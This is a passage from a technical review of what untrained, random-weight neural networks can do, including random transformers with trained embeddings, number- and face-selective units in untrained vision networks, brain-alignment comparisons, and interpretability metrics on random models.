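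A ResNet with 110 layers reached 69.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 in this way, compared with 93.3 percent after full training. Training about 8,300 values, or 0.48 percent of the total, thus gave 71 percent of full training's improvement over chance. When Frankle and colleagues instead trained two randomly chosen weights for each feature, accuracy was 17 to 21 percentage points lower. They had to train 8 to 16 such weights per feature to match γ and β, so the position of the trained values mattered as well as their number.

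The accuracy of ResNets with trained scales and shifts rose from 48 percent with 14 layers to 82 percent with 866. Random transformers did not improve with depth, but the comparison is uneven because each extra ResNet layer adds trained parameters, while an extra transformer layer adds only frozen weights.

On ImageNet, a 200-layer network with only its batch normalization parameters trained had the right class among its top five guesses for 32 percent of images. Training the readout too raised this to 57 percent, but training the readout alone gave 2.7 percent. As with the random transformers, training the readout achieved little unless parameters earlier in the network were also trained.

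Training pushed between a quarter and a third of the γ values very close to zero. Frankle and colleagues set these values to exactly zero without any loss of accuracy, so part of what the network had learned was, in effect, a mask that switched off whole features.

Biases can also do this, because a sufficiently negative bias keeps a ReLU unit's output at zero for every input in a limited range. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (Williams, Ryoo and colleagues, 2024) uses this to prove that a wide enough network with one hidden layer and random weights can approximate any continuous function on such a range when only its biases are trained. The proof starts from a small trained network that approximates the function. If the random network is wide enough, it will almost certainly contain units whose weights are close to those of each unit in the small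 network. The proof gives these units suitable biases and switches off the rest with strongly negative ones.

The proof requires enormous widths, but the experiments needed far fewer units. Williams and colleagues used the same random weights, in a network with 32,000 hidden units, for seven tasks that involved recognizing handwritten characters or items of clothing. They trained a separate set of 32,000 biases for each task, so only the trained part was specific to a task, as when a separate mask is used for each task. On most tasks, accuracy was similar to that of a fully trained network with about 25 million weights. It was clearly worse only on cursive Japanese characters.

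With the same 10,000 random units, training biases gave 93.4 percent accuracy on digit recognition, and training masks over whole units gave 91.9 percent. The two methods relied on overlapping but different sets of units. Biases probably did slightly better because they can also adjust the units that stay on.

### Transformers with random attention

Embedding-only training freezes attention and the MLPs together, so it cannot show which one limits the network. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, froze them separately. In their Frozen-QK network, only the query and key matrices stay random. Frozen-MLP has random MLPs. In MixiT, a fixed random matrix sets how much each position contributes to every other, regardless of the tokens.

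| Measure | Fully trained | Frozen-MLP | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the value for a marker (%) | 100 | 100 | 97.0 | 11.2 |
| Ten-digit addition (%) | 98.6 | not reported | 100 | 100 |
| Bits memorized per trained weight | 2.98 | 1.13 | 2.25 | 2.18 |
| Loss on Wikipedia text | 2.78 | not reported | 3.07 | 3.73 |

Frozen-QK can look up values even though its query and key matrices are random, because these matrices compare vectors that come from trained parts of the network. Training can arrange the vectors so that tokens attend to the right tokens. The network forms an induction head, a two-step circuit that also appears in fully trained transformers. First, each value's vector takes in information about the marker before it. Then, when a marker is repeated, it attends to the value that carries information about that marker.

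Zhong and Andreas saw a similar pattern when they trained only the embeddings. In both studies, then, retrieval did not require learned query and key matrices. MixiT's failure suggests that retrieval still needs attention that depends on the content of the tokens.

Zhong and Andreas argued that their tasks were difficult, citing as partial evidence that a transformer with simple sums in place of attention got only 26.4 percent on ten-digit addition. MixiT, whose attention also ignores content, solved the task. One probable reason is that its many attention heads have different random patterns, which give its trained MLPs several mixtures of the tokens to work with. On the parentheses task, MixiT's accuracy rose from 78 percent with 4 heads to 92 percent with 256. Success at addition is therefore weak evidence that a network contains a specialized attention circuit.

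The memorization results also help explain why random transformers store so little. Freezing the MLPs reduced storage much more than freezing the query and key matrices, so the frozen MLPs are probably the main reason. Embeddings can hold some of a model's knowledge, but full training seems to store most of it more efficiently in the MLPs. This qualifies Zhong and Andreas's interpretation of their own result, which was that embeddings could hold much of a model's knowledge.

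Dong and colleagues found that depth also hurt embedding-only training. On ten-digit addition, its accuracy fell from 100 percent with two layers to 23.5 percent with eight, while MixiT stayed at 100 percent with 16. In deeper random transformers, the vectors of different tokens became more alike, much as random ReLU layers make different inputs more similar. MixiT's random matrices are scaled in a way that prevents this.

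They propose that this collapse also explains subspace selection, since it leaves fewer usable directions. The explanation is good for the failure of deep random transformers but seems less convincing for two-layer ones, where the collapse is mild and fully trained networks are often just as concentrated.

Depth may also have affected a less favourable result in *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), which tested a six-layer random transformer as a control for frozen layers from Gemma, a trained language model. On one task with yes-or-no outputs, the random transformer's training loss stayed at chance for 50,000 steps. It learned something on copying and addition, but did worse than both the Gemma layers and a trained LSTM of matched size.

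### How much of the solution is in the embeddings?

There is a good argument that the untrained random layers perform some of the computation. The embedding layer handles each token separately, so it cannot add two digits or compare two markers. The network also cannot have memorized the answers, because there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers and only about 100,000 trained parameters, yet it adds new pairs correctly.

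It does not follow that those layers contain an algorithm for addition. In modular addition, the trained embeddings place the numbers around circles, as they do in fully trained networks. If each number a becomes an angle of 2πa/199, adding numbers means adding angles. For example, 150 and 100 become about 271 and 181 degrees, which add up to 92 degrees after a full turn, the angle for 51. The formula

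cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

reduces the remaining work to a few products, which many kinds of nonlinear layer can approximate. Most of what is specific to modular addition is then already in the embeddings.

Experiments with other networks support this. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary fully connected network on modular addition with several encodings of the numbers. The network memorized the training sums long before it could solve new ones when each number had its own unrelated input, but it learned to do both at the same time when the numbers were encoded as sines and cosines.

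They also initialized an eight-layer transformer with embeddings from a small, partly trained network. The whole procedure was about five times faster than training the transformer from scratch. The small network solved only 30 percent of new sums when they took its embeddings, so even incomplete embeddings were useful to a network with a different architecture.

A suitable encoding can even make a neural network unnecessary. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) studied kernel machines, which make predictions from a fixed kernel. On the original encoding of the numbers, a kernel machine fitted the training sums but got almost all new ones wrong. It solved the task after the researchers passed the inputs through a random circulant matrix, in which each row is the previous one shifted by one place. The matrix's entries were random, but its shifted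 rows encoded the ring structure of the numbers.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, take this to its extreme. They put specially constructed vectors, called a soft prompt, before the input of a transformer with one random attention layer. Each prompt vector encodes a sample point xᵢ and the value yᵢ that the wanted function has there. For an input x, the output is then approximately

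Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

and h sets how quickly a sample's influence fades with distance. If the function is 2 at 0 and 4 at 1, for example, and h is 0.5, the output at 0.25 is about 2.54.

Each vector is the solution to a few linear equations, and Gaussian weights almost surely allow a solution if the network is wide enough. With enough samples, the method can approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions. Here the random layer only compares and averages, and the prompt is in effect a table of the function's values.

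"Already implemented" is therefore too strong, at least for modular addition. Zhong and Andreas qualify the claim by saying that the random network performs the task up to a choice of encoding, but that choice can include most of the solution. The claim is more convincing for the needle task, where the structure of attention provides a way to compare tokens and MixiT had no substitute for it. Untrained transformers seem to have a set of general operations, such as comparing, mixing and nonlinear combination, that trained embeddings can put to use.

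Training can also adapt the middle layers to random embeddings. *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) describes a language model whose token embeddings were images of random black and white pixels, kept fixed during training. Training the other layers still worked, but took 5 to 10 times as long. Useful structure in the embeddings makes learning easier, but a transformer can learn without it if its middle layers can change.

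Finding a familiar structure inside a trained model is weak evidence about where learning took place. Random transformers with trained embeddings also develop induction heads and circular number embeddings. An induction head in a fully trained model may therefore depend on learned query and key matrices, or on learned vectors that pass through matrices no better than random ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a related problem with sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding features.

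## Number, face and brain-like responses in untrained vision networks

Untrained image networks, like untrained transformers, have structure that researchers usually credit to learning. Some trained image networks contain units that respond most strongly to a certain number of dots, or to faces, as some neurons in monkeys do. Trained image networks also predict brain recordings well enough that neuroscientists use them as models of the visual cortex. Networks with random weights also have these properties, to varying degrees.

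### Units tuned to number

Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, searched for number units in a network trained only to recognize objects. They showed it 336 images of dots, covering 16 numbers from 1 to 30. One set had round dots of random size and spacing, another kept the total area and density of the dots constant, and a third used varied shapes spread over a constant area. These controls were meant to exclude units that respond only to brightness or crowding.

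For every unit in the last convolutional layer, an analysis of variance tested whether the response depended on the number of dots, the set of images, or a combination of the two. A unit counted as number-selective if number was the only significant effect (p < 0.01). Of the 37,632 units, 3,601 (9.6 percent) met this criterion. Each responded most to one number and less to numbers further away, much like neurons in the monkey's prefrontal cortex.

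Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, then found such units in an untrained AlexNet, which they made by shuffling the weights within each layer of a trained one. Shuffling destroys the learned filters but keeps the distribution of the trained weights, so some influence of training remained. Other researchers have since found number-selective units in networks with ordinary randomly drawn weights.

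Se-Bum Paik's group, which made this discovery, traces the tuning to units with simpler behaviour. The responses of some units rise steadily with the number of dots, while those of others fall. A unit in a later layer that adds a rising and a falling response can peak in between, as in this invented example:

| Number of dots | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising unit | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
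| Falling unit | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Sum of the two, minus 4, after ReLU | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The last unit responds most strongly to four dots. The two responses have to level off at different points, because two straight lines would add up to another straight line, with no peak in the middle. With thousands of random combinations, a layer will contain units that peak at many different numbers.

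Responses that rise or fall with the number of dots probably need no learning, because number is hard to separate from other visual properties. For example, when the total area of the dots stays the same, their total outline length grows with the square root of their number. Sixteen dots therefore have twice as much outline as four, and random filters can respond to outlines.

### Do the units respond to number itself?

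Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that the number units were a statistical artifact. When they gave random weights to the network that Nasr and colleagues had used, 12.8 percent of its units passed the same test, more than in the trained network. They then increased the number of images for each combination of number and set from the seven that Nasr and colleagues had used. With 20, only about 2 percent of the trained network's units passed, and with 80 none did. The share in the untrained network also fell rapidly.

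Zhang and Wu attributed the result to the small number of images relative to the huge number of units. But if no unit responded to number or to the set of images, about 1 percent (some 370 units) would still pass by chance, however many images the researchers used. Chance therefore does not explain the 12.8 percent or the fall to zero.

A better explanation is the requirement that the set of images have no significant effect. With 80 images per combination, a test can detect effects about a third as large as it can with seven, so units whose responses depend slightly on the dots' size or spacing pass with seven images and fail with 80. The units seem to respond to number, but nearly all of them also respond to the dots' appearance.

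The resemblance to monkey neurons is also weaker evidence than it seems. Zhang and Wu obtained similar curves from untrained networks by grouping units by preferred number and averaging the responses within each group. This procedure guarantees a peak at the preferred number, but not a smooth decline on either side.

When Zhang and Wu trained the same architecture to identify the number of dots, 68.4 percent of its units passed the stricter test, and about 60 percent still passed with 100 images per combination. Even so, the network's accuracy fell from 95.6 to 64.2 percent when dot sizes varied 50 percent more than during training. So units can be selective for number across a given range of images even if the network has no general concept of number.

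### What training adds to number sense

The count of number-selective units is a poor measure of what training contributes. *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* reports 23 number-sensitive units before learning and 62 after it in a network that learned from unlabelled images. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* reports a fall in AlexNet, from 7.7 percent of units with random weights to 5.7 percent after training on photographs, although the trained units were more sharply tuned.

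The untrained AlexNet was almost as useful as the trained one for judging which of two images contained more dots. A linear classifier trained on the activity of the last convolutional layer was right 84.5 percent of the time with the untrained network and 85.4 percent with the trained one, where chance is 50 percent. With dots and backgrounds of other colours, training the network improved accuracy by 0.9 to 6.4 percentage points.

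The difference between the trained and untrained networks was larger on a harder task, in which the classifier had to choose which of two images of black and white dots had the larger proportion of white. In some pairs, the other image had more white dots in total. For example, four white dots out of six are a larger proportion than six out of twelve, but a smaller number. Young children also find such pairs difficult and improve with age. On these pairs, the untrained network was 49.9 percent accurate, which is chance level, and the trained network was 60.6 percent accurate. Random features evidently carry information about quantity in general but do not distinguish different kinds of quantity, such as proportion and number.

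The researchers measured the angle between the direction in which the layer's activity changes with number and the direction in which it changes with proportion, to see how training separates the two. A step along one direction also moves the activity half a step along the other if they are 60 degrees apart, and not at all if they are 90 degrees apart. Training on photographs widened the angle in all 12 architectures tested. It also reduced the overlap between the responses to different combinations of number and proportion.

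They then altered the activity of trained networks to change one of these properties at a time. More overlap made both quantities harder to read out. Changing the angle hardly affected accuracy, probably because a newly fitted readout can compensate for it. But with a wider angle, removing the activity related to one quantity impaired the readout of the other less. The trained networks' better accuracy is therefore more likely due to the reduced overlap than to the wider angle, which makes the two quantities more independent.

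Training had this effect even without labels. Networks trained on unlabelled photographs or on structured synthetic images also separated the quantities, though none had been trained to count or judge proportions.

### Units that prefer faces

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, looked for face-selective units in 100 copies of AlexNet with random weights. They used greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of objects, and matched the categories for brightness, contrast, size, position and how similar the images within each category were. They used a rank-sum test, which compares the order of the responses and ignores their size, to check whether each unit responded more strongly to faces than to other images.

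On average, 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer (0.58 percent) passed, with a standard deviation of 63 units between networks. The threshold was p < 0.001, uncorrected for the number of tests, so about 22 units would pass in favour of faces by chance. Most of the 250 are therefore not false positives. The share was no higher than chance in the first two layers (0.008 and 0.047 percent) but rose to 0.49 percent in the third, probably because units in the early layers receive input from too small a part of the image to respond to a whole face.

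The selectivity also held for images that Baek and colleagues had not used to select the units. In each of four new sets of faces, including computer-generated ones, a randomly chosen face produced a higher response than a randomly chosen non-face image in at least 73 percent of pairs. Intact faces produced a higher response than scrambled ones in 88 percent of pairs, so the units respond to the arrangement of a face as well as its parts.

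A large population of random units will contain some that respond selectively to almost any category whose images look alike, including faces. Random ReLU layers keep similar inputs close together, so a given unit tends to respond similarly to all the faces. With 43,264 units, some will happen to respond strongly to that whole group. Units selective for other categories should therefore exist too, and Baek and colleagues found some that were selective for flowers and other objects. They concluded that faces may not be special in this respect.

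A filter that was face-selective at one position in the image was usually not selective in the same way at another, so Baek and colleagues counted each position as a separate unit. These units seem to respond to how a centred face lines up with their part of the image, which is simpler than finding a face anywhere.

In the same paper, the number of face units hardly changed when the researchers varied the spread of the weights from 5 to 200 percent of the usual value. This is largely expected, because rescaling the weights of a ReLU network without bias terms does not change the order of its responses, so a rank-sum test should give about the same result. The face units were also as selective on average as face neurons in monkeys, but the full distributions of selectivity differed clearly between the two groups when tested.

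Baek and colleagues also searched for the images that each unit responded to most strongly. One method used a network trained on photographs to generate candidates, so the face-like results could partly reflect what that network had learned. The other built images from light and dark blobs and also produced face-like patterns, which is better evidence that the units themselves respond most strongly to face-like images.

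Selective responses without selective wiring also occur in biological networks. *Selectivity and Sparseness in Randomly Connected Balanced Networks* cites recordings from the visual cortex of mice whose eyes had just opened. The neurons responded selectively, although experimenters detected no preferential connections between neurons with similar preferences.

### Features that people can recognize

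Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, tested whether a unit's preferences make sense to people, which statistical tests don't show. Participants saw 24 images that a channel in the last layer responded to strongly, or 24 that it responded to weakly, and then chose which of two other groups of images matched them.

Participants were right 68 percent of the time with an untrained network, 87 percent after the network had learned from 10,000 unlabelled photographs, and 96 percent with a conventional network trained on all of ImageNet. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the untrained network achieved about 39 percent of the conventional network's improvement over chance, and the lightly trained one about 80 percent.

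Even the untrained version had designed spatial filters, which were fixed wavelets that detect edges of particular widths and directions. Only the weights that combined the channels were random. Training replaced these weights, one layer at a time, with the combinations that varied most across photographs. When the researchers trained only the last layer and left the others random, accuracy was just 60 percent. The last layer produced recognizable features only when the earlier layers were trained too.

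### Predicting brain activity with a fitted regression

Neuroscientists usually compare a network with the brain by means of a readout. They show the same images to the network and to a person or monkey, and then fit a linear model that predicts the recorded responses from the network's features. For functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood flow, they fit one model to each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue. If y contains a voxel's responses to the images and X the network's features, ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimize

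‖y − Xw‖² + α‖w‖².

The second term penalizes large weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses to images not used in the fitting. Passi and colleagues, for instance, used about 9,000 images to fit each model and 1,000 to test it.

To predict brain activity with an untrained network, researchers keep the network's random weights fixed and fit only a regression from its units to brain data. Individual units need not behave like neurons, because the regression can combine thousands of them.

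Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner studied how much the architecture contributes to such predictions in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (2025). According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they compared dozens of wide, randomly initialized networks with recordings from monkeys and humans. The monkey data came from V4, an intermediate visual area, and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late area important for recognizing objects. The human data came from fMRI.

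Convolutional networks did best when successive layers had both fewer positions and more channels. For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours contains 150,528 numbers. A layer with 7 by 7 positions and 3,072 channels contains just as many, but each number describes a large part of the image in one of 3,072 ways. Such convolutional networks came close to classic pretrained models. Making fully connected networks and transformers wider helped much less.

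As a random network gets wider, its features get closer to the fixed kernel of its architecture, so the kernels of convolutional networks with pooling seem to suit visual responses better than those of the other architectures. In *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, a commentary on the study, Wang and Ponce (2025) also see structure alone as part of the reason networks match brains.

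*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* used an evolutionary search to find convolutional architectures that matched brain recordings well with random weights. The resulting networks matched the recordings better than pretrained classifiers did. But the brain data had guided the choice of wiring, so these networks were fitted to data in much the same sense as a network with a learned mask. Their scores are therefore little evidence of how well an architecture matches the brain when it hasn't been selected to do so.

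### Early and late visual areas

In a doctoral thesis, Farahat (2025) reports that sufficiently complex convolutional networks with random weights predict responses well in early visual cortex but not in late visual cortex. This is plausible, because random filters with pooling respond to stripes of a particular width and direction, as do many neurons in the first visual area, V1. Late areas respond to objects, and there is no reason to expect random filters to single out objects.

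The result is hard to reconcile with Kazemian and colleagues' good predictions of V4 and IT. Their networks were very wide, which may explain part of the difference. The choice of comparison model also matters, since a network can predict nearly as well as older trained models and still do much worse than a better model would.

The evidence for V1 is also less clear than it first appeared. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* found that an untrained network matched V1 better than a trained one, but only on images larger than those used in training. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, tested this advantage again on two fMRI datasets. With ridge regression, the trained network matched V1 better in both datasets, and did so for all eight participants in the larger one.

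The earlier result came from representational similarity analysis, which involves no fitting. It measures how much the responses to each pair of images differ in the network and in the brain, then checks whether the two sets of differences agree. Some voxels respond more strongly than others to every image. If the analysis leaves this common pattern in the data, the measured differences mostly reflect how strongly each image drives V1 as a whole, which depends on contrast. In the larger collection, the untrained network led by 0.116 when the pattern was left in. The lead disappeared (−0.009) when Leutenegger removed the influence of overall response strength. With that collection's standard normalization, none of 28 versions of the analysis favoured the untrained network.

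A much simpler model, using only the brightness and local contrast of different parts of the image, did better than either network in the regressions. The networks trained for this comparison were small, and larger ones might beat this baseline. Still, a good V1 score for random filters may largely reflect image properties that are easy to compute without any network.

Training makes a clearer difference in late visual areas. After Passi and colleagues trained their network on just 1,000 unlabelled photographs, its predictions for high-level visual cortex were substantially better than the untrained version's. Additional training with labels further improved the later layers' predictions. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine architectures in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* and found that they predicted responses in human inferior temporal (IT) cortex well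 after being both trained and fitted to the brain data.

Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021), in *Brain hierarchy score*, measured how well the order of a network's layers matches the order of visual areas in the brain. For each unit in a network, they found the visual area whose activity best predicted it, and for each voxel, the network layer that best predicted it. A network scores highly if its early layers match early areas and its late layers match late ones. Trained AlexNet scored 0.42, while a comparison between human brains gave 0.59. Across 29 architectures, the untrained versions generally scored lower than the trained ones, and their later layers resembled later brain areas less closely.

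Trained networks had their most consistent advantage over untrained ones in predicting recordings from inside the brain. *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (2024) used electrode recordings from seven epilepsy patients, aged 4 to 19, as they watched films. It predicted the activity from 14 networks that process images, text or both, each with trained and with random weights. The trained versions predicted the activity better at every electrode compared, and their correlations with the recordings were 0.107 higher on average.

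This result is consistent with Kazemian and colleagues' findings. Most of the 14 networks were transformers, which benefit little from width without training, and none had an architecture adapted to work with random weights. Many of the electrodes were also outside the visual cortex, and the films included speech. The recordings show that ordinary untrained networks are poor substitutes for trained ones across much of the brain, but they leave open how well a convolutional network designed for random weights would have done.

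### Dimensions that untrained networks share

Networks trained separately often represent images in similar ways, but untrained networks resemble one another too. The similarity between trained networks may therefore not all come from learning, though researchers sometimes take it as evidence that learning leads them to the same solution. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) developed a way to compare the similarity among trained networks with the similarity among untrained ones.

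They divided the activity of each layer into principal components, which are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the activity varies along them. They then used ridge regression to predict the values of each component, or dimension, from the activity of every other network in a group. A dimension's universality is the median correlation between its predicted and actual values. It is near 1 when the other networks contain the same information and near 0 when the dimension is peculiar to one network. They measured brain similarity in the same way, by predicting the dimension from the fMRI responses of eight people to 872 photographs.

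In 20 copies of ResNet-18 trained from different random weights, most dimensions were specific to one network and had little in common with the brain. A few were both widely shared across the networks and very similar to the brain. The same pattern appeared among 19 networks with different architectures and among nine trained on different tasks. Fewer than ten of the most widely shared dimensions were enough to preserve most of a network's similarity to the brain.

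Chen and Bonner then repeated the analysis on 20 untrained copies of ResNet-18 with the same random seeds. Some dimensions were again present in every network. Because these networks were untrained, the shared dimensions must arise from the statistics of photographs passing through random convolutional filters. Overall contrast is a plausible example, because it affects the responses of almost any set of filters.

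The shared dimensions of untrained networks were much less similar to the brain than those of trained networks. Brain similarity rose steeply among the most universal dimensions in trained networks, but only gradually in untrained ones. The rank correlation between universality and brain similarity was higher without training, at 0.84 compared with 0.61. But rank correlation measures only how consistently two quantities rise together, and in the untrained networks brain similarity rose consistently while remaining low.

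Agreement between networks therefore does not by itself show that they have learned the same thing. In this experiment, the evidence for learning was the increase in the networks' similarity to the brain after training.

Similarities between networks before training may also influence how similar they are afterwards. *To Align or Not To Align* found that the overlap in nearest neighbours between randomly initialized versions of two vision architectures predicted the overlap between their trained versions, with a correlation of 0.69 across 21 pairs. Initial overlap accounted for roughly half of the variation in final overlap. The architecture could affect both measurements separately, so the correlation does not prove that training preserves a network's initial neighbours.

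## Measuring training's share with an untrained control

An untrained network's score means little on its own. An accuracy of 53 percent on CIFAR-10 is far better than guessing and far worse than a modern trained network. The untrained share places the score between two others:

S = (U − B) / (T − B).

U is the untrained network's score, T is the trained network's score, and B is the score of a baseline such as guessing. S is 0 when the untrained network matches the baseline, and 1 (or 100 percent) when it matches the trained network. The value of S depends heavily on the baseline, the quality of the training, and which untrained network serves as the control.

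### A worked example

The greyscale CIFAR-10 experiments of Saxe and colleagues supply all the numbers. Their best random network reached 53.2 percent and their best trained one 59.5 percent. With ten classes, guessing gives 10 percent, so

S = (53.2 − 10) / (59.5 − 10) = 43.2 / 49.5 = 87 percent.

A linear classifier on raw pixels, with no network, scored 28.2 percent. With that as the baseline, S is 25.0 / 31.3, or 80 percent. Using the chance baseline credits the random network with all the accuracy the classifier could have got from the pixels alone, so the pixel baseline is better for measuring what the random filters add.

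The trained score, T, matters even more. In 2011, Saxe and colleagues fine-tuned their networks for only 80 steps. Okoshi and colleagues later got 94.1 percent on CIFAR-10 by training all the weights of a ResNet-18. The table uses the same 2011 random network throughout and changes only T.

| Trained score | Share over chance | Share over raw pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 59.5 (Saxe and colleagues) | 87% | 80% |
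| 94.1 (trained ResNet-18) | 51% | 38% |
| 100 (highest possible) | 48% | 35% |

The best current scores lie between the last two rows. These rows also mix different experiments, because ResNet-18 is a much deeper network and the greyscale images lacked the colour in standard CIFAR-10. Calculating a proper share for ResNet-18 would require a readout on an untrained ResNet-18. Jarrett and colleagues made a better-matched comparison with their two-stage network, which scored 47.5 percent with random filters and 70.5 percent after training. Measured above chance, the random-filter score is 62 percent of the trained score.

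S is also meaningful only when the trained network clearly beats the baseline, which is the method without a network. In the solar-wind test, the baseline scored 0.341, the untrained network 0.337 and the trained network 0.306. The formula gives an S of 11 percent, which is meaningless because the trained network did worst.

The comparison also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose an untrained network's predictions correlate with brain activity at 0.05 and a trained network's at 0.10. The untrained network's score is then 50 percent of the trained network's. If researchers report the squared correlation, which is the fraction of variance explained, it is 25 percent.

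### Why no single split is correct

Architecture and training interact, so the amount that training adds depends on the architecture. A share of 80 percent therefore does not mean "80 percent architecture, 20 percent training".

The modular-addition experiments of Zhong and Andreas are an extreme case. A transformer of width 16 with trained embeddings and random middle layers got 1.3 percent of sums right, while one with all its weights trained got 97.2 percent. Chance is about 0.5 percent, so the random middle layers' share of the accuracy above chance was less than 1 percent. At width 1,024, the transformer with random middle layers got 100 percent of sums right, so training those layers could not improve its accuracy.

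The narrow random network falls 98.7 points short of perfect accuracy, and how we divide that gap between width and training depends on which we change first. If we widen the network first, width gets credit for all 98.7 points. If we train the narrow network first, training gets credit for 95.9 points and width for the remaining 2.8. Both calculations are correct, and the data give no reason to prefer either order.

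Here width and training can replace each other. In other cases, architecture and training each achieve little alone. Gradient descent could fit Teney and colleagues' network of random sine waves to the training data, but the network did not generalize because its architecture had no useful bias. The untrained share includes only what the architecture achieves before training, and anything that requires both counts toward training's share. The untrained share therefore doesn't measure the full importance of the architecture.

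### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Interpretability researchers study a network's internal activity to work out what it computes. This is difficult in language models, partly because they seem to represent more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions. This arrangement, called superposition, works as long as only a few features are active at a time.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the combined features. This small network has one very wide hidden layer and learns to reproduce the activity of one layer of the language model while using only a few of its hidden units, or latents, at a time. Researchers hope that each latent will correspond to one understandable feature. There are usually tens of thousands of latents, so another language model explains them and scores the explanations.

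In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Thomas Heap and colleagues tested whether such scores depend on training. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five variants.

| Variant | Weights of the layers | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step-0 | Pythia's actual weights before training | Also from before training |
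| Re-randomized, including embeddings | New random draws with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Drawn in the same way |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | New random draws, as above | Trained |
| Noise input | Trained | A new random vector each time a token occurs |

For each variant, the researchers trained autoencoders on 100 million tokens of text. The autoencoders had 64 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 then read passages in which a latent was active and wrote an explanation of that latent. To score the explanation, the researchers marked tokens in other passages and asked the model which passages had the right tokens marked. The score is the probability that a correctly marked passage ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

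In the largest model, the trained and random variants had overlapping scores, while the noise-input variant scored near chance. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activity of the trained and random models about equally well. In the smallest models, the random variants scored lower than the trained variant, which is consistent with an earlier study that found a clear difference in one-layer transformers.

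Consistent inputs were apparently enough for a good score. The random variants scored well, as trained Pythia did, and in all of these models a token always had the same embedding. The noise-input variant would have been misleading as the only control, because trained Pythia scored far above it, which might have suggested that the score detects learned features.

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates the variants. For each latent, they calculated how its activity was spread over different tokens:

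H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the fraction of the activity that falls on token i. A latent that responds only to the token "the" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. In random models it tended to stay low, so their latents mostly responded to one token or a few. "This latent responds to the word 'the'" is an easy explanation to get right, which would account for the good scores.

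But high entropy alone doesn't indicate abstraction, because the noise-input variant had high entropy in every layer. A latent is a good candidate for a learned feature only if it responds to many tokens and has an explanation that works.

It is less clear why a random network should have such tidy latents. The network may preserve structure that is already in its input. Suppose an input has the form x = Dz, where z lists many features, few of them active, and D packs them into fewer dimensions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same form but different feature directions. Alternatively, random layers may create sparse structure themselves. When Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise through a small random network, the output was almost as easy to describe with a few latents as the output for structured input. They found some evidence for both explanations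 and did not settle which matters more.

The experiments used one model family, one text collection and one model to write the explanations. They imply that a high average score is not evidence that autoencoders find something a model learned in training, though they may still do so.

### A test in which random models had almost no features

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, found what looks like the opposite. They tested 175 concepts, such as animals or emotions, without using autoencoders. For each concept, they checked whether the sign of any single dimension separates the concept's tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. If a dimension is positive for a fraction p of the concept's tokens and q of the others, its score is (1 + |p − q|)/2. A dimension that is positive for 80 percent of animal words and 20 percent of other words scores 0.8. The threshold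 for a detectable concept was 0.75.

All 175 concepts were detected in the trained versions of Qwen and Gemma, as were 168 of the 171 that Mistral's vocabulary allowed in trained Mistral. When the same architectures had random weights, the counts were 0 for Qwen, 0 for Gemma and 11 for Mistral. A search that did not start from chosen concepts found only one feature across the three random models. It grouped the tokens "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding", which have no obvious connection.

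The two results are compatible. Heap and colleagues' random models had features for individual tokens, while the sign method counts only patterns that many related tokens share. With random embeddings, the vectors for "cat" and "dog" are no more alike than those for any other pair. Nalagatla and colleagues also gave the models each token on its own, so context could not connect related tokens. If their random models had random embeddings, as the description implies, the control was almost certain to fail.

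It also cannot show that the layers above the embeddings learned anything, because the trained embedding matrices alone separated the concepts almost perfectly. A control with trained embeddings and random layers, like one of Heap and colleagues' variants, would be a harder test and might keep many of the features.

The same paper also used random models in a more informative way. When the researchers plotted every dimension of a model's activity across its layers, they saw a diamond-shaped lattice. Random models produced the lattice too, so it could not have come from learning, and training changed only the pattern inside it.

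### Which untrained network?

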